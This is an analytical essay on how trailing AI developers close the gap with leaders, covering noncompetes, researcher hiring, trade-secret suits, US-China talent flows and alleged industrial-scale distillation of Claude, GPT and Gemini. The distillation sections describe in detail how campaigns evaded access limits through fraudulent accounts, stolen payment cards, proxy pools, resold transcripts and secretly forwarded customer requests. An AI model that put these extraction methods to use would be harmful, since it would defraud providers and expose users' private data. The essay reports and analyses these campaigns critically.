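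Noncompetes don't clearly increase innovation either. Johnson, Lipsitz and Pei (2023), in *Innovation, Inventor Mobility, and the Enforceability of Noncompete Agreements*, examined many changes in state law and found that stricter enforcement led firms to invest more in research but reduced patenting overall. They attribute the decline partly to inventors changing employers less often, which slowed the spread of knowledge.

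### Noncompetes for AI staff today

In April 2024, the US Federal Trade Commission adopted a nationwide ban on nearly all noncompetes, similar to California's rule. A federal court in Texas struck it down that August, before it took effect, and the commission dropped its appeal in September 2025. State law therefore still governs noncompetes. The ban's failure changes little for the leading AI companies, since most of their American researchers work in California. Since January 2024, California has also treated noncompetes signed elsewhere as void, although courts outside the state need not agree.

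British courts enforce noncompetes that they consider reasonable, and Google DeepMind uses them. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that the company had kept some of its staff in Britain from joining competitors for up to a year after they left, while continuing to pay them. If followers are four to six months behind, a year is long enough for most of what a researcher knows about specific models to become outdated. General skill in training models lasts longer, so the researcher is still useful to a new employer after the wait. The British government began consulting on limits to noncompetes, including a possible ban, in November 2025.

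Companies that can't forbid people to leave can make leaving expensive. AI companies pay much of their compensation in shares, which employees usually receive in installments over four years. A researcher who was granted $8 million in shares and leaves after 18 months keeps $3 million and gives up $5 million. If the company's value has tripled in the meantime, the loss is $15 million, and a rival has to offer that much just to make up for it. This favors whichever company investors currently think is winning. Companies also add to these incentives when rivals try to hire their staff. In August 2025, during Meta's recruiting drive, OpenAI reportedly promised many of its researchers and engineers special bonuses spread over two years. Competition also improves terms for new employees. By that December, OpenAI had dropped the minimum time they must stay before receiving any shares, according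 to the Wall Street Journal.

### Suing over what people took

A company that can't stop an employee from joining a rival may still sue over stolen files. Elon Musk's xAI sued OpenAI in September 2025, after eight engineers and executives had left for OpenAI in quick succession. xAI alleged that one engineer, Xuechen Li, had uploaded its entire source code to a personal cloud account, and that another, Jimmy Fraiture, had copied code to his own device.

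Judge Rita Lin dismissed the case in February 2026. Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*, a commentary by a lawyer in the field, explains that xAI had described what the employees did before joining OpenAI, but not what OpenAI did. The complaint said the two engineers had been in touch with the same OpenAI recruiter through Signal, an encrypted messaging app, but it did not claim that OpenAI had received the code or made the job offers conditional on getting it.

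In some American states, xAI might have relied on "inevitable disclosure", the argument that a person in a similar new job can't help using the old employer's secrets. California's courts reject this doctrine because it would in effect be a noncompete. Gilson warned in 1999 that it could undo the advantages of California's law.

xAI tried again and lost again in June 2026, this time without permission to amend its complaint. The judge held that asking a new hire to talk about past work is not the same as encouraging theft, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026). For followers this matters more than the fate of the stolen code, because such conversations are how a good deal of know-how changes hands.

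xAI had more success against Li himself. It obtained an emergency order that barred him from working at OpenAI until he had deleted its files, and OpenAI withdrew his job offer. As Beck Reed Riden points out, this weakened the case against OpenAI, which could hardly have used the knowledge of someone who never started work there.

Even a company whose case survives this stage would have trouble proving that a rival used its secrets. In 2019 the self-driving car company WeRide won an early order against AllRide, a competitor founded by WeRide's former chief executive. An expert testified that nobody could have independently developed what AllRide demonstrated ten weeks after a key employee left WeRide. AllRide had also mounted its radar in the same unusual place on the roof as WeRide. Such clues are rare with language models, because every developer improves quickly and even the people who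 build a model cannot say which part of the code or data produced a given ability.

Criminal law is a stronger deterrent against copying documents. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. He had copied thousands of pages about the company's AI chips and computing systems while setting up his own business in China. Prosecutors could prove this because he had moved files, which left evidence that a researcher carrying the same lessons in memory would not leave.

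### Researchers between the United States and China

China trains more top AI researchers than it employs. MacroPolo, then a research group at the Paulson Institute in Chicago, traced the authors of papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference:

| Share of top AI researchers | 2019 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| First degree in China | 29% | 47% |
| Working in China | 11% | 28% |
| Working in the United States | 59% | 42% |

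The change is large for three years. China's share has grown largely because more researchers now stay there from the start, and less because Chinese researchers are leaving America. A 2025 Carnegie Endowment study found that 87 of 100 leading Chinese researchers who had worked at American institutions in 2019 were still at one. A study from Stanford's Hoover Institution traced the careers of about 200 researchers credited on DeepSeek's papers and found that more than half had never studied or worked outside China. Only about a quarter had ever had an American affiliation.

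A few senior people have moved from American AI companies to Chinese ones. Wu Yonghui left Google in early 2025 to lead AI research at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. Later that year Tencent hired Yao Shunyu, an OpenAI researcher who had worked on AI agents, as its chief AI scientist. Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, took his doctorate in the United States. Chinese companies may have learned more from returnees than their small number suggests, because one well-placed person can pass on a great deal. But DeepSeek's record suggests that a strong trailing developer can do well with mostly local staff.

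Pay still gives researchers a reason to work in the United States. Epoch AI estimates that junior research scientists earn about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. The American salaries are still about twice as high after adjusting for the cost of living. Epoch AI guesses that pay is partly why the great majority of Chinese researchers who go to American institutions stay there.

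China's government has tried to keep its AI experts from leaving or sharing what they know. In early 2025, the Wall Street Journal reported that the authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid traveling to the United States. The Information reported that some DeepSeek staff had to hand in their passports. In March 2026, the Financial Times reported that the authorities had barred two of the founders of the AI start-up Manus from leaving the country while officials reviewed Meta's purchase of the company. Such limits protect Chinese companies' know-how, but they may make researchers abroad more reluctant to come home, and they cut Chinese staff off from informal conversations at American conferences.

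### Whether hiring narrows the gap

Epoch AI doubts that movement between companies helps followers much overall. Researchers move in both directions between OpenAI and Mistral, and the companies with the most compute can pay the most for the best people. The team-hiring deals by Microsoft, Amazon and Google fit this view, as do the departures from Thinking Machines. If leaders hire the strongest researchers from other companies, free movement could widen the gap between leaders and followers.

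Pay isn't the only reason researchers change employers. In 2025 the venture-capital firm SignalFire found that engineers at OpenAI were eight times as likely to leave for Anthropic as engineers at Anthropic were to leave for OpenAI. For Google DeepMind the ratio was nearly eleven to one, even though Anthropic was much smaller than Google. Large companies also can't easily match the appeal of founding a new company, which may offer more control and a bigger stake.

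Counting moves in each direction also misses how much each person brings. Someone who leaves a leader for a follower knows things the follower doesn't, whereas someone going the other way may be talented but has fewer secrets to share. And the leader keeps its own knowledge when an employee leaves, so it can win most of the bidding and still lose its exclusivity. If n people understand a new method, and each has a chance q of joining a rival within six months, the chance that all of them stay is

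(1 − q)ⁿ.

If 100 people know a method and each has a 4% chance of leaving, the chance that none of them leaves is 1.7%. If higher pay halves the number who leave, that chance rises to 13%. Noncompetes that reduced departures by 8.1%, as in Michigan, would raise it only to 2.4%. Cutting the number of people who know the method from 100 to five has a far larger effect, raising the chance to 82%.

The formula overstates how fast secrets reach followers. It assumes that people decide independently whether to leave and that each of them knows the whole method, when most know only part of it. Many also join another leader, which doesn't help a follower until someone leaves that leader too. Even if a follower learns the method, it may not have enough compute to use it. Hiring therefore probably does more to help a well-funded rival catch up sooner than to make up for a tenfold shortage of chips.

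## Mass collection of rivals' outputs, 2025 to 2026

A trailing developer can also learn from a rival by training on its model's outputs. In 2023, Stanford researchers used 52,000 answers from an OpenAI model to train Alpaca. By 2026, American companies and security agencies were accusing Chinese developers of collecting millions of answers through accounts that broke the companies' rules.

The first complaints were about DeepSeek, and OpenAI began raising them privately soon after R1 came out in January 2025. In a report that year, the House Select Committee on China judged it "highly likely" that DeepSeek had unlawfully distilled OpenAI's models to make R1, according to testimony to the committee by Mahmood (2026) of the America First Policy Institute. In September 2025, DeepSeek denied that R1 had learned by copying OpenAI's reasoning examples.

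### The accusations and the counts

On February 12, 2026, OpenAI sent the committee a memo accusing DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American models. OpenAI said the methods had become better disguised, according to a Bloomberg report in the Taipei Times (2026). OpenAI blamed DeepSeek employees, Just Security reports.

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published the same day, describes one campaign of more than 100,000 prompts, apparently meant to reproduce the reasoning of Google's Gemini model in languages other than English. Google did not name a company or country, and said such attempts came from private companies and researchers worldwide. It also said it spotted the campaign in progress and protected the reasoning traces, so this is evidence of an attempt more than of a success.

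On February 23, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. In a letter to two senators dated June 10, it accused operators affiliated with Alibaba of running a larger campaign through almost 25,000 accounts, according to Euronext's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026). In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) described campaigns by seven Chinese developers since February, including the phone maker Xiaomi and SenseTime, which is best known for image recognition.

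| Accuser and date | Accused | Exchanges | Period | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, February | not named | over 100,000 prompts | not given | – |
| Anthropic, February | MiniMax | over 13 million | not given | – |
| Anthropic, February | Moonshot | over 3.4 million | not given | – |
| Anthropic, February | DeepSeek | over 150,000 | not given | – |
| Anthropic, June | Alibaba | over 28.8 million | April 22 to June 5 | 640,000 |
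| Anthropic, September | Alibaba | over 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| Anthropic, September | Moonshot | over 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| Anthropic, September | DeepSeek | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Anthropic, September | Zhipu AI | over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Anthropic, September | Xiaomi | over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

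The last column divides each count by the number of days in its period, taking "May to July" to mean all 92. The totals alone are misleading because the periods differ in length. DeepSeek's count is a twelfth of Alibaba's, but its daily rate is more than half of Alibaba's. The periods for the two Alibaba counts overlap by about five weeks, so adding them would count some exchanges twice. DeepSeek's figure rose from 150,000 to 12.1 million between February and September, but some of that rise may come from Anthropic getting better at detection.

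All these counts come from the accusers, nearly all from Anthropic. Anthropic has explained some of its reasons for blaming particular companies. Account data matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff and led to specific researchers at DeepSeek. The timing of MiniMax's requests fitted its published product plans, and when Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. In some cases, other companies had seen the same users on their own services. If this is accurate, it is good evidence that the developers were behind the requests, rather than ordinary Claude users in China.

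The volume is weaker evidence. At its peak, Alibaba's campaign made nearly 3 million exchanges a day from just over 3,500 accounts, or one per account every 100 seconds around the clock. A coding agent can easily send requests that often, though nobody chats at that rate. Anthropic therefore also looks for near-identical requests that arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill.

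Anthropic also has an interest in how people read its figures, because it supports limits on chip sales to China. In February it argued that these campaigns strengthen the case for such limits, because people who don't know about them would take Chinese companies' progress as proof that the limits had failed. This interest is a reason to want an outsider to check the counts, though it doesn't make them wrong.

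### Proxy services, resold transcripts and redirected customers

Anthropic does not sell Claude in China or to the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies, so a Chinese developer needs a go-between. Most use proxy services, also called transfer stations, which control large pools of accounts, send customers' requests to the American model and pass back the answers. According to Anthropic, the services open many of these accounts under false identities and sometimes use stolen payment cards or access credentials. One network had more than 20,000 accounts at the same time.

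AI developers are only some of the relay services' customers. A Chinese app studio used one to run invented personalities on more than 20 dating apps, and another relay served over a dozen unrelated customers within days. Because customers share these services, it is harder to tell who sent which requests. Some accounts in a pool that Anthropic attributes to Alibaba also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so a count based on accounts could easily attribute one company's requests to another.

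A proxy service can also keep a copy of every conversation it handles. Anthropic says that many operators do this without their users' knowledge and sell the transcripts to AI developers. SenseTime bought such transcripts from data vendors, who had obtained them from third-party applications and routing services. In 2023, Vicuna's developers had collected similar material for free from ChatGPT users who chose to post their conversations. A developer that buys transcripts doesn't need an Anthropic account, and its purchases would not appear as separate requests in Anthropic's logs. Anthropic's counts could therefore understate how much trailing developers have collected, even if they overstate how much any one company requested.

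According to Anthropic, MiniMax went further and set up its own proxy service through a shell company with no visible link to MiniMax. The service offers models from Anthropic and OpenAI but none from China, not even MiniMax's. Anthropic concludes that MiniMax wanted users' conversations for training. That is plausible, though MiniMax could also have wanted to make money by reselling popular models.

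Followers also used their own customers' requests. Over ten days, Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 of them to Claude and showed customers Claude's answers as if its own Kimi model had written them. Anthropic says Moonshot kept at least some of the exchanges and extracted training data from them. DeepSeek did much the same with selected requests from people using its models through coding tools such as Claude Code. Xiaomi answered its customers with its own model, but saved their sessions and later ran them through Claude.

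This gives a trailing developer real questions as well as good answers. Self-Instruct had to use GPT-3 to invent tasks, many of them with wrong answers, whereas a company with paying customers receives realistic tasks every day. Anthropic suspects that Xiaomi offered a free trial of its MiMo-V2-Pro model partly to attract foreign developers whose sessions it could use, because most of the requests to Claude began as the trial was ending. The timing is consistent with that suspicion, but free trials are also a common way to sell software.

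Customers had no say in this and probably did not know about it. The forwarded requests contained live credentials for a Russian government database and video surveillance data on a person in Chengdu, from a user whom Anthropic thinks was probably affiliated with the Chinese military. The fact that Anthropic received these files is some of the strongest evidence in its report, because Chinese officials and companies would have little reason to knowingly send them to an American company.

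### Four uses of a rival's model

The Chinese developers used American models for several purposes, all of which the accusers call distillation. The simplest was to collect answers for supervised fine-tuning, as Alpaca's makers had done. MiniMax concentrated on coding and using software tools. Xiaomi had Claude write both sides of conversations between a programmer and a model. DeepSeek asked for harmless replies to questions about dissidents and party leaders, probably to teach its own models to steer away from censored topics.

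Reasoning traces were a more valuable target. Anthropic says that Alibaba converted traces from Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 into fine-tuning examples and used them to train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. It also accuses Moonshot, DeepSeek and Zhipu AI of collecting traces. American companies devoted much of their defensive work in 2026 to hiding these traces.

A follower can also use a rival's model to grade its own model's attempts during reinforcement learning. This helps with tasks that a program can't score, such as choosing the best of 16 replies to a customer's complaint. The follower could send each reply to Claude with a list of criteria and use Claude's scores as rewards, without training its model on any replies written by Claude. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek used Claude in this way, and Zhipu AI used it to judge its models' outputs and filter its training data.

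Finally, the developers used Claude as a programmer. Alibaba used it to help build reinforcement-learning tasks and internal systems, and for research on model architecture. SenseTime used it to write the software that processed its purchased transcripts, and to start and monitor training runs. This kind of help is useful even if none of Claude's text enters a training set. Any company that writes software benefits from Claude in this way, and an AI developer can get the same help from any sufficiently good model, including its own.

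An exchange in the table can belong to any of these uses. If a follower has Claude grade 16 attempts at each of a million questions, it generates 16 million exchanges, about as many as Anthropic reported for all three companies in February, but gets no answers to imitate. Anthropic says that most of the 3 million or more exchanges it attributed to Zhipu AI over ten days in June were used to clean up material the company had already collected. It also says that 770,609 exchanges passed through the cleaning step in the same ten days, which is hard to reconcile with "most".

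### The joint advisory

On September 8, 2026, the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI published a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (Zhipu AI) of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. The agencies believe the Chinese government probably knew about the campaigns. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026) points out that they do not claim the government directed them.

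The agencies list the American models that each company supposedly used, but the DeepSeek list conflicts with their own timeline. They say that DeepSeek drew on twelve models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. Three of those models came out after that period. OpenAI released GPT-5 and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 in August 2025, and Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 at the end of September.

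DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 on January 20, 2025. At most three of the twelve models were available in time to help train the original R1: GPT-4, GPT-4o and what the agencies call "GPT-4 Mini", probably GPT-4o mini. Claude 3.7 came out in February 2025, Claude Sonnet 4 in May and Grok 4 in July. The agencies also list a "GPT-4 Nano", a name OpenAI never used. They presumably mean GPT-4.1 nano, which came out in April 2025.

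The most likely explanation is that the agencies used "V3" and "R1" for the updated versions that DeepSeek kept releasing. The V3 series reached V3.2, which DeepSeek finished in December 2025 and could have trained on answers from GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5. In that case, the agencies may have named the right models but given the wrong period. Either way, the list cannot show that the original R1, which surprised investors in January 2025, was trained on outputs from Claude, Gemini or GPT-5. It also doesn't settle whether R1 was trained on outputs from GPT-4o, as was first suspected.

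The mistake also weakens the agencies' claim that DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure is misleading because it leaves out the true cost of data obtained by distillation. The figure does leave out earlier work on data, as DeepSeek acknowledged. But it covers a training run that ended in 2024, so the missing cost can't include answers from models released in 2025.

Moonshot's list raises other doubts because it includes gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI had published for anyone to use, and GPT-3, which was long out of date by mid-2025. The agencies may have listed every model that turned up in their evidence, whether or not it contributed much. In their passages on DeepSeek and Moonshot, they do not explain how they know which models the companies used.

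The most important claim about Moonshot is that it trained Kimi K3 on answers from Claude Fable 5. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, made this accusation on July 22, six days after K3's release, according to SiliconANGLE's *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI* (2026). He also said that Moonshot had built an internal platform for large-scale distillation, according to Gokce's *China says AI progress driven by ‘self-reliance’* (2026). Anthropic's September account of Moonshot names Opus, not Fable. It mentions one distillation case involving its Fable or Mythos class of models, but the only attempt on Fable that it describes in detail is by Zhipu AI, which gave up.

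Anthropic launched Fable 5 on June 9, five weeks before K3 came out. Five weeks would be enough to fine-tune a nearly finished model on new answers, but not to pretrain a model of K3's size. The accusation could therefore be true and still explain only a small part of K3's ability. The government may have evidence that it has not published.

The agencies also claim that distillation is the "critical core" of these companies' work. They infer this mainly from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, but the conclusion does not follow, because a company might collect a hundred million answers and find most of them useless. Helen Toner, who leads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and once sat on OpenAI's board, took a more careful position in April in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (Toner, 2026). She found strong evidence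 that Chinese companies were training on American models' outputs, but thought it unlikely that this was the only or even the main reason they kept up.

The agencies' advisory is also not fully independent confirmation of the companies' allegations, because some of it may repeat what the companies told the government. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had been sharing information about such campaigns since about April, and Anthropic passes its findings to the authorities.

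### Replies from China

The accused companies have mostly said nothing in public. None of the six named in the advisory answered The Next Web's request for comment. Alibaba did not respond to questions about the June letter from Reuters or from the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper that was defending the company. From July 10, Alibaba banned its staff from using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, calling it a security risk, according to TechRadar's *Alibaba is banning its workers from using Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic had been tracking markers that indicated which users were in China. The ban suggests that some Alibaba staff had been using the tool, but they may have used it for programming without collecting anything for training.

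Chinese officials have been much more vocal. After Kratsios accused Moonshot, the Chinese Ministry of Commerce replied on July 27, in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026), that the charges had no evidence or legal basis. It argued that Chinese models now appear too soon after American ones for copying to explain them, and that some already lead the world. The short interval is evidence against the idea that Moonshot built K3 mainly from Fable's answers, but it is much weaker evidence against the use of older Claude models, which had been available for months. A trailing developer can also keep collecting answers while it trains, and switch to each new model as it appears, as MiniMax reportedly did.

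The ministry responded again on September 9, the day after the advisory. According to the translation in National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* (2026), it called distillation a neutral technique that model companies everywhere use, and accused Washington of using national security to protect a few companies' profits. It also objected to American companies' geographical restrictions as unfair. Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning credited China's progress to "technological self-reliance", according to AP's *China hits back at US claims of ‘malicious’ AI distillation*.

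These replies argue that Chinese companies did not do what the Americans allege, but also that everyone does it. The two defenses don't fit together very well, and the second has become more prominent. Neither ministry has addressed the specific claims about fraudulent accounts or about customers' requests that ended up with Anthropic. Those are the claims the companies could most easily rebut if they were false.

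### The charge of hypocrisy

Critics say the American companies trained their own models on other people's work without asking. Anthropic is an obvious target because authors sued it for downloading about seven million pirated books, and it agreed in September 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle. Elon Musk, whose company xAI competes with Anthropic, mocked it for complaining about the theft of "the stuff Anthropic stole from human coders", as quoted in Fudan University's *America's "Adversarial Distillation" Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026). Chen and Zhang (2026) made the same argument in the Global Times, in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*. Their expert, Tian Feng, who used to run a research institute at SenseTime, said that Chinese companies had advanced by using lawful data. Three months later, Anthropic accused SenseTime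 of buying harvested transcripts.

The criticism extends to Google. Ars Technica's *Attackers prompted Gemini over 100,000 times while trying to clone it* (2026) called the company's talk of intellectual property theft "somewhat loaded".

A second version of the charge is that American companies build on Chinese models. In March 2026 the coding company Cursor released Composer 2 without mentioning that it had started from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Cursor admitted this after developers noticed the name in the model's responses, and said that only about a quarter of the total compute had gone into the base model. Fortune's *Moonshots Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable level territory* (2026) also mentions that Thinking Machines used Kimi to generate training data. But Moonshot had published Kimi's weights so that others could build on them, whereas Anthropic does not let competitors train on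 Claude and does not serve China. Cursor can fairly be blamed for hiding its use of Kimi, but it did not need fake accounts to get access to the model.

The charge about books is harder to answer because the authors hadn't given permission either. An American company that defends training on books without the authors' consent can't easily call it theft when someone trains on its model's answers without permission. Anthropic's treatment of authors doesn't excuse what others do to Anthropic, but it makes the company's moral language sound selective. Toner describes the campaigns more soberly as a breach of contract terms.

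The dispute over books also suggests a better way to judge the Chinese developers. In June 2025 a California court considered the training separately from how the company had obtained the material. It held that training on lawfully acquired books could be fair use, but let the authors' claims over pirated copies go ahead. By the same reasoning, training on a rival's answers might be defensible if a company obtained them honestly. Using false identities and stolen payment cards, or secretly forwarding customers' private files, would still be wrong, regardless of what Anthropic did with books.

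## How much training on rivals' outputs is worth

Anthropic has counted the exchanges that Chinese developers had with Claude, but nobody has published a measurement of how much those exchanges improved their models. The best evidence is indirect and consists of rough estimates of the compute that such data saves, arguments about how developers train reasoning models, and experiments on small models.

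### From exchanges to tokens

Nathan Lambert, who writes Interconnects, assumed that each exchange with Claude contained 10,000 to 25,000 tokens. The table applies that range to three of Anthropic's exchange counts and compares the results with the 4.3 billion tokens DeepSeek used to distill R1 into smaller models and the roughly 20 billion in Olmo 3's fine-tuning set.

| Developer and date of count | Exchanges | Tokens | Compared with R1's set | Compared with Olmo 3's set |
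|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, February | 150,000 | 1.5 to 3.8 billion | 0.3 to 0.9 times | 0.1 to 0.2 times |
| MiniMax, February | 13 million | 130 to 325 billion | 30 to 76 times | 6.5 to 16 times |
| Alibaba, September | 151 million | 1.5 to 3.8 trillion | 350 to 880 times | 75 to 190 times |

On these assumptions, MiniMax had far more text than it needed for fine-tuning, and Alibaba had between a tenth and a quarter as much text as DeepSeek used to pretrain V3.

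The totals probably count a lot of text several times, because software that uses a model through an API normally resends the whole conversation with every request. If a coding session has 20 requests and each adds 1,000 tokens, the first exchange contains 1,000 tokens, the second 2,000 and the last 20,000. Together they contain 210,000 tokens, an average of 10,500 per exchange, but only 20,000 tokens of distinct text.

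The NSA, CISA and FBI advisory describes "billions of tokens across millions of exchanges", which may mean an average closer to 1,000 tokens per exchange. At that rate Alibaba would have collected about 150 billion tokens, still seven times the size of Olmo 3's set. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) reports that the agencies also say Zhipu AI took billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to develop its models' reasoning. Even a few billion would be about as much as DeepSeek needed for the smaller models it trained on R1's outputs.

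But the amount of text is a poor guide to its value. In Interconnects, Lambert expected DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges to have a negligible effect on its next model, although by his assumption they could have contained nearly as much text as R1's set. In many of the exchanges, DeepSeek asked Claude to grade answers or rewrite politically sensitive ones, which gives a model little reasoning to imitate. Developers also use many tokens to clean up existing data, which leaves little text for training.

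Extra data also brings diminishing returns. In the Nvidia study *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025), Liu, Yang and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on seven collections of R1's answers, from 36,000 to 2.2 million examples. Accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of questions and of the number of answers per question, and new questions helped more than extra answers to old ones. If that pattern held for larger collections, each doubling would add about the same gain, so a follower that collected 100 times as much data would get less than seven times the gain from one doubling. *Towards Revealing the Effectiveness of Small-Scale Fine-tuning in R1-style Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that fine-tuning on fewer than 1,000 examples matched the results of reinforcement learning.

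### Epoch AI's estimate of the saving

In April 2026, Epoch AI asked whether a developer with a tenth of the leaders' compute could keep up with them. It considered three ways of making up the difference: inventing better methods, copying the leaders' methods, and using the leaders' models.

Richer companies can test more ideas, and the Transformer, scaling laws and reasoning models all came from Google or OpenAI, though a shortage of chips pushes developers to find methods that need less computing power, such as DeepSeek's GRPO. Copying methods also helps the leaders. Epoch AI had heard by word of mouth that Anthropic reproduced OpenAI's reasoning method within about two weeks of o1's announcement.

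Training on a rival's outputs is different, since a leader has less to learn from a weaker model. Epoch AI's evidence for how much it saves comes from three places:

- Small Qwen models trained on R1's traces reached scores on MATH that would otherwise have taken orders of magnitude more pretraining compute. On the science questions of GPQA the saving was only several-fold.
- Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size with a sixth as many training tokens. Distillation was only one part of the process, so six is an upper limit on what it contributed.
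- OpenAI's "mini" models plausibly have several times fewer parameters than the models they were distilled from. Human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini only about 56% of the time.

These figures measure different things (compute, data and parameters), and Epoch AI calls the evidence patchy. It guesses that distillation shrinks a tenfold gap severalfold but does not close it.

DeepSeek trained the R1 students on text alone, as *OpenThoughts* (Guha, Marten and colleagues, 2025) also describes. One of Epoch AI's notes mistakenly says that the students had access to R1's probabilities. The R1 results are therefore more relevant than Epoch AI realized to followers who use an API, provided they can get the traces.

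A several-fold saving could make a large difference to the lag. An R-fold gap in compute means a lag of log R / log g years if compute requirements fall g-fold each year. Dividing R by the saving gives the following lags for a developer that starts with a tenfold gap:

| Saving from distillation | Remaining gap | Lag if g = 3 | Lag if g = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 10 times | 25 months | 12 months |
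| threefold | 3.3 times | 13 months | 6 months |
| fivefold | 2 times | 8 months | 4 months |

A developer can therefore trail the leaders by four to six months, the lag Epoch AI measured for open-weight models in early 2026, and still have much less compute than they do.

However, the table probably overstates the benefit of distillation, because it applies the saving to all of a developer's compute. Epoch AI's examples concern the training of a single model, while most compute goes to experiments. Suppose a follower has a budget of $100 million, of which $25 million is for the final run. If distillation makes the final run five times cheaper and changes nothing else, the total falls only to $80 million. To have the effect shown in the table, distillation would also have to reduce spending on experiments. It may do this to some extent, since a company that can buy good examples of a skill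 has less need to discover how to produce them.

Epoch AI gives several other reasons for caution. A student much smaller than its teacher loses ability, and Epoch AI would be surprised if one a hundred times smaller kept the same broad range of skills. Distilled models may also do better on popular benchmarks than in general use. Leaders can withhold their best models. And a follower still has to do its own reinforcement learning, the point sceptics of distillation emphasize most.

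### Why reinforcement learning needs the model's own attempts

In reinforcement learning, researchers call the model in training the policy. Training is on-policy when the model learns from text it has just written, and off-policy when the text comes from an older version of itself or from another model, as in fine-tuning on Claude's answers.

Let o be a possible attempt at a problem, π(o) the probability that the model writes it, and r(o) its reward. The model's average reward is

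J = Σ_o π(o) r(o),

and the change to its parameters that raises J fastest is

∇J = Σ_o π(o) r(o) ∇log π(o).

The last factor, ∇log π(o), is the change that makes attempt o more likely. The developer can't compute the sum over every possible attempt, but because each one is weighted by π(o), they can estimate it by sampling some attempts from the model and averaging the results.

If a rival's model wrote the attempts, with probabilities μ(o), they no longer occur in the right proportions. The developer would have to weight each one by π(o)/μ(o), and for long texts this correction becomes useless. Suppose the student gives a typical token 95% of the probability that the teacher gives it. After 1,000 tokens the ratio is 0.95¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 5 × 10⁻²³, so the attempt gets almost no weight. R1's traces averaged more than 5,000 tokens. A follower that uses an API also usually doesn't know μ(o),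 so it can't calculate the ratio.

Another, more intuitive reason is that a student may make mistakes its teacher never does. If the student often drops minus signs, for example, the teacher's traces contain no example of that mistake or of how to recover from it. When the student tries problems itself, it makes the mistake, gets no reward and learns to avoid it. Liu and colleagues followed the on-policy rule strictly. Their model made 8 or 16 attempts at each of 128 questions, and they updated it once before generating new attempts with the changed model. This kept training stable and stopped the model from settling too early on a narrow set of answers.

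A rival's outputs can still make reinforcement learning much easier to start. GRPO needs at least one successful attempt at a question. A model that succeeds with probability p gets one or more of 16 attempts right with probability

1 − (1 − p)¹⁶.

If p is 0.1%, this is 1.6%. If fine-tuning on a rival's solutions raises p to 5%, it becomes 56%, and the model can learn from 35 times as many of the questions. A follower could also get started without a rival's solutions, by having its model try each problem thousands of times and fine-tuning it on the few successes. That takes more compute, but DeepSeek's R1-Zero showed that a strong base model can do without any rival's reasoning examples.

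For these reasons Lambert, writing in Interconnects, doubts that distillation is crucial to the Chinese companies' progress. The best models need large-scale reinforcement learning, and the companies' published research shows that they have excellent systems for it. But he thinks that training on a rival's outputs can greatly improve a model at a skill its developer has no process of its own for training. In early 2026, Claude was an unusually good teacher model for agentic tasks, but he expected other models to catch up within months.

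He also describes distillation as a way of getting more compute. Generating training data takes a lot of compute, and the Olmo 3 team spent millions of GPU-hours on it. A company that can't buy enough chips can pay for answers from a model running on someone else's chips. Getting access to a forbidden API is also much easier than smuggling in tens of thousands of GPUs.

The on-policy argument doesn't apply when a follower uses Claude only to grade its own model's attempts, which it can do throughout reinforcement learning. Lambert thought it extremely unlikely that DeepSeek had used Claude as a grader directly in a training run during the campaign Anthropic reported in February, because the requests were spread over so many accounts. But a follower can also use Claude's grades to train its own grading model.

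### What controlled experiments have found

Liu and colleagues measured how much of a better starting point survives reinforcement learning. They took Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math-7B, fine-tuned it on R1's answers, and then trained it by reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming. The scores are percentages:

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench v6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's own 7-billion-parameter student | 55.5 | 39.0 | 34.1 |
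| Liu and colleagues' student, fine-tuned only | 62.0 | 48.4 | 43.8 |
| The same after reinforcement learning | 72.6 | 64.8 | 52.1 |

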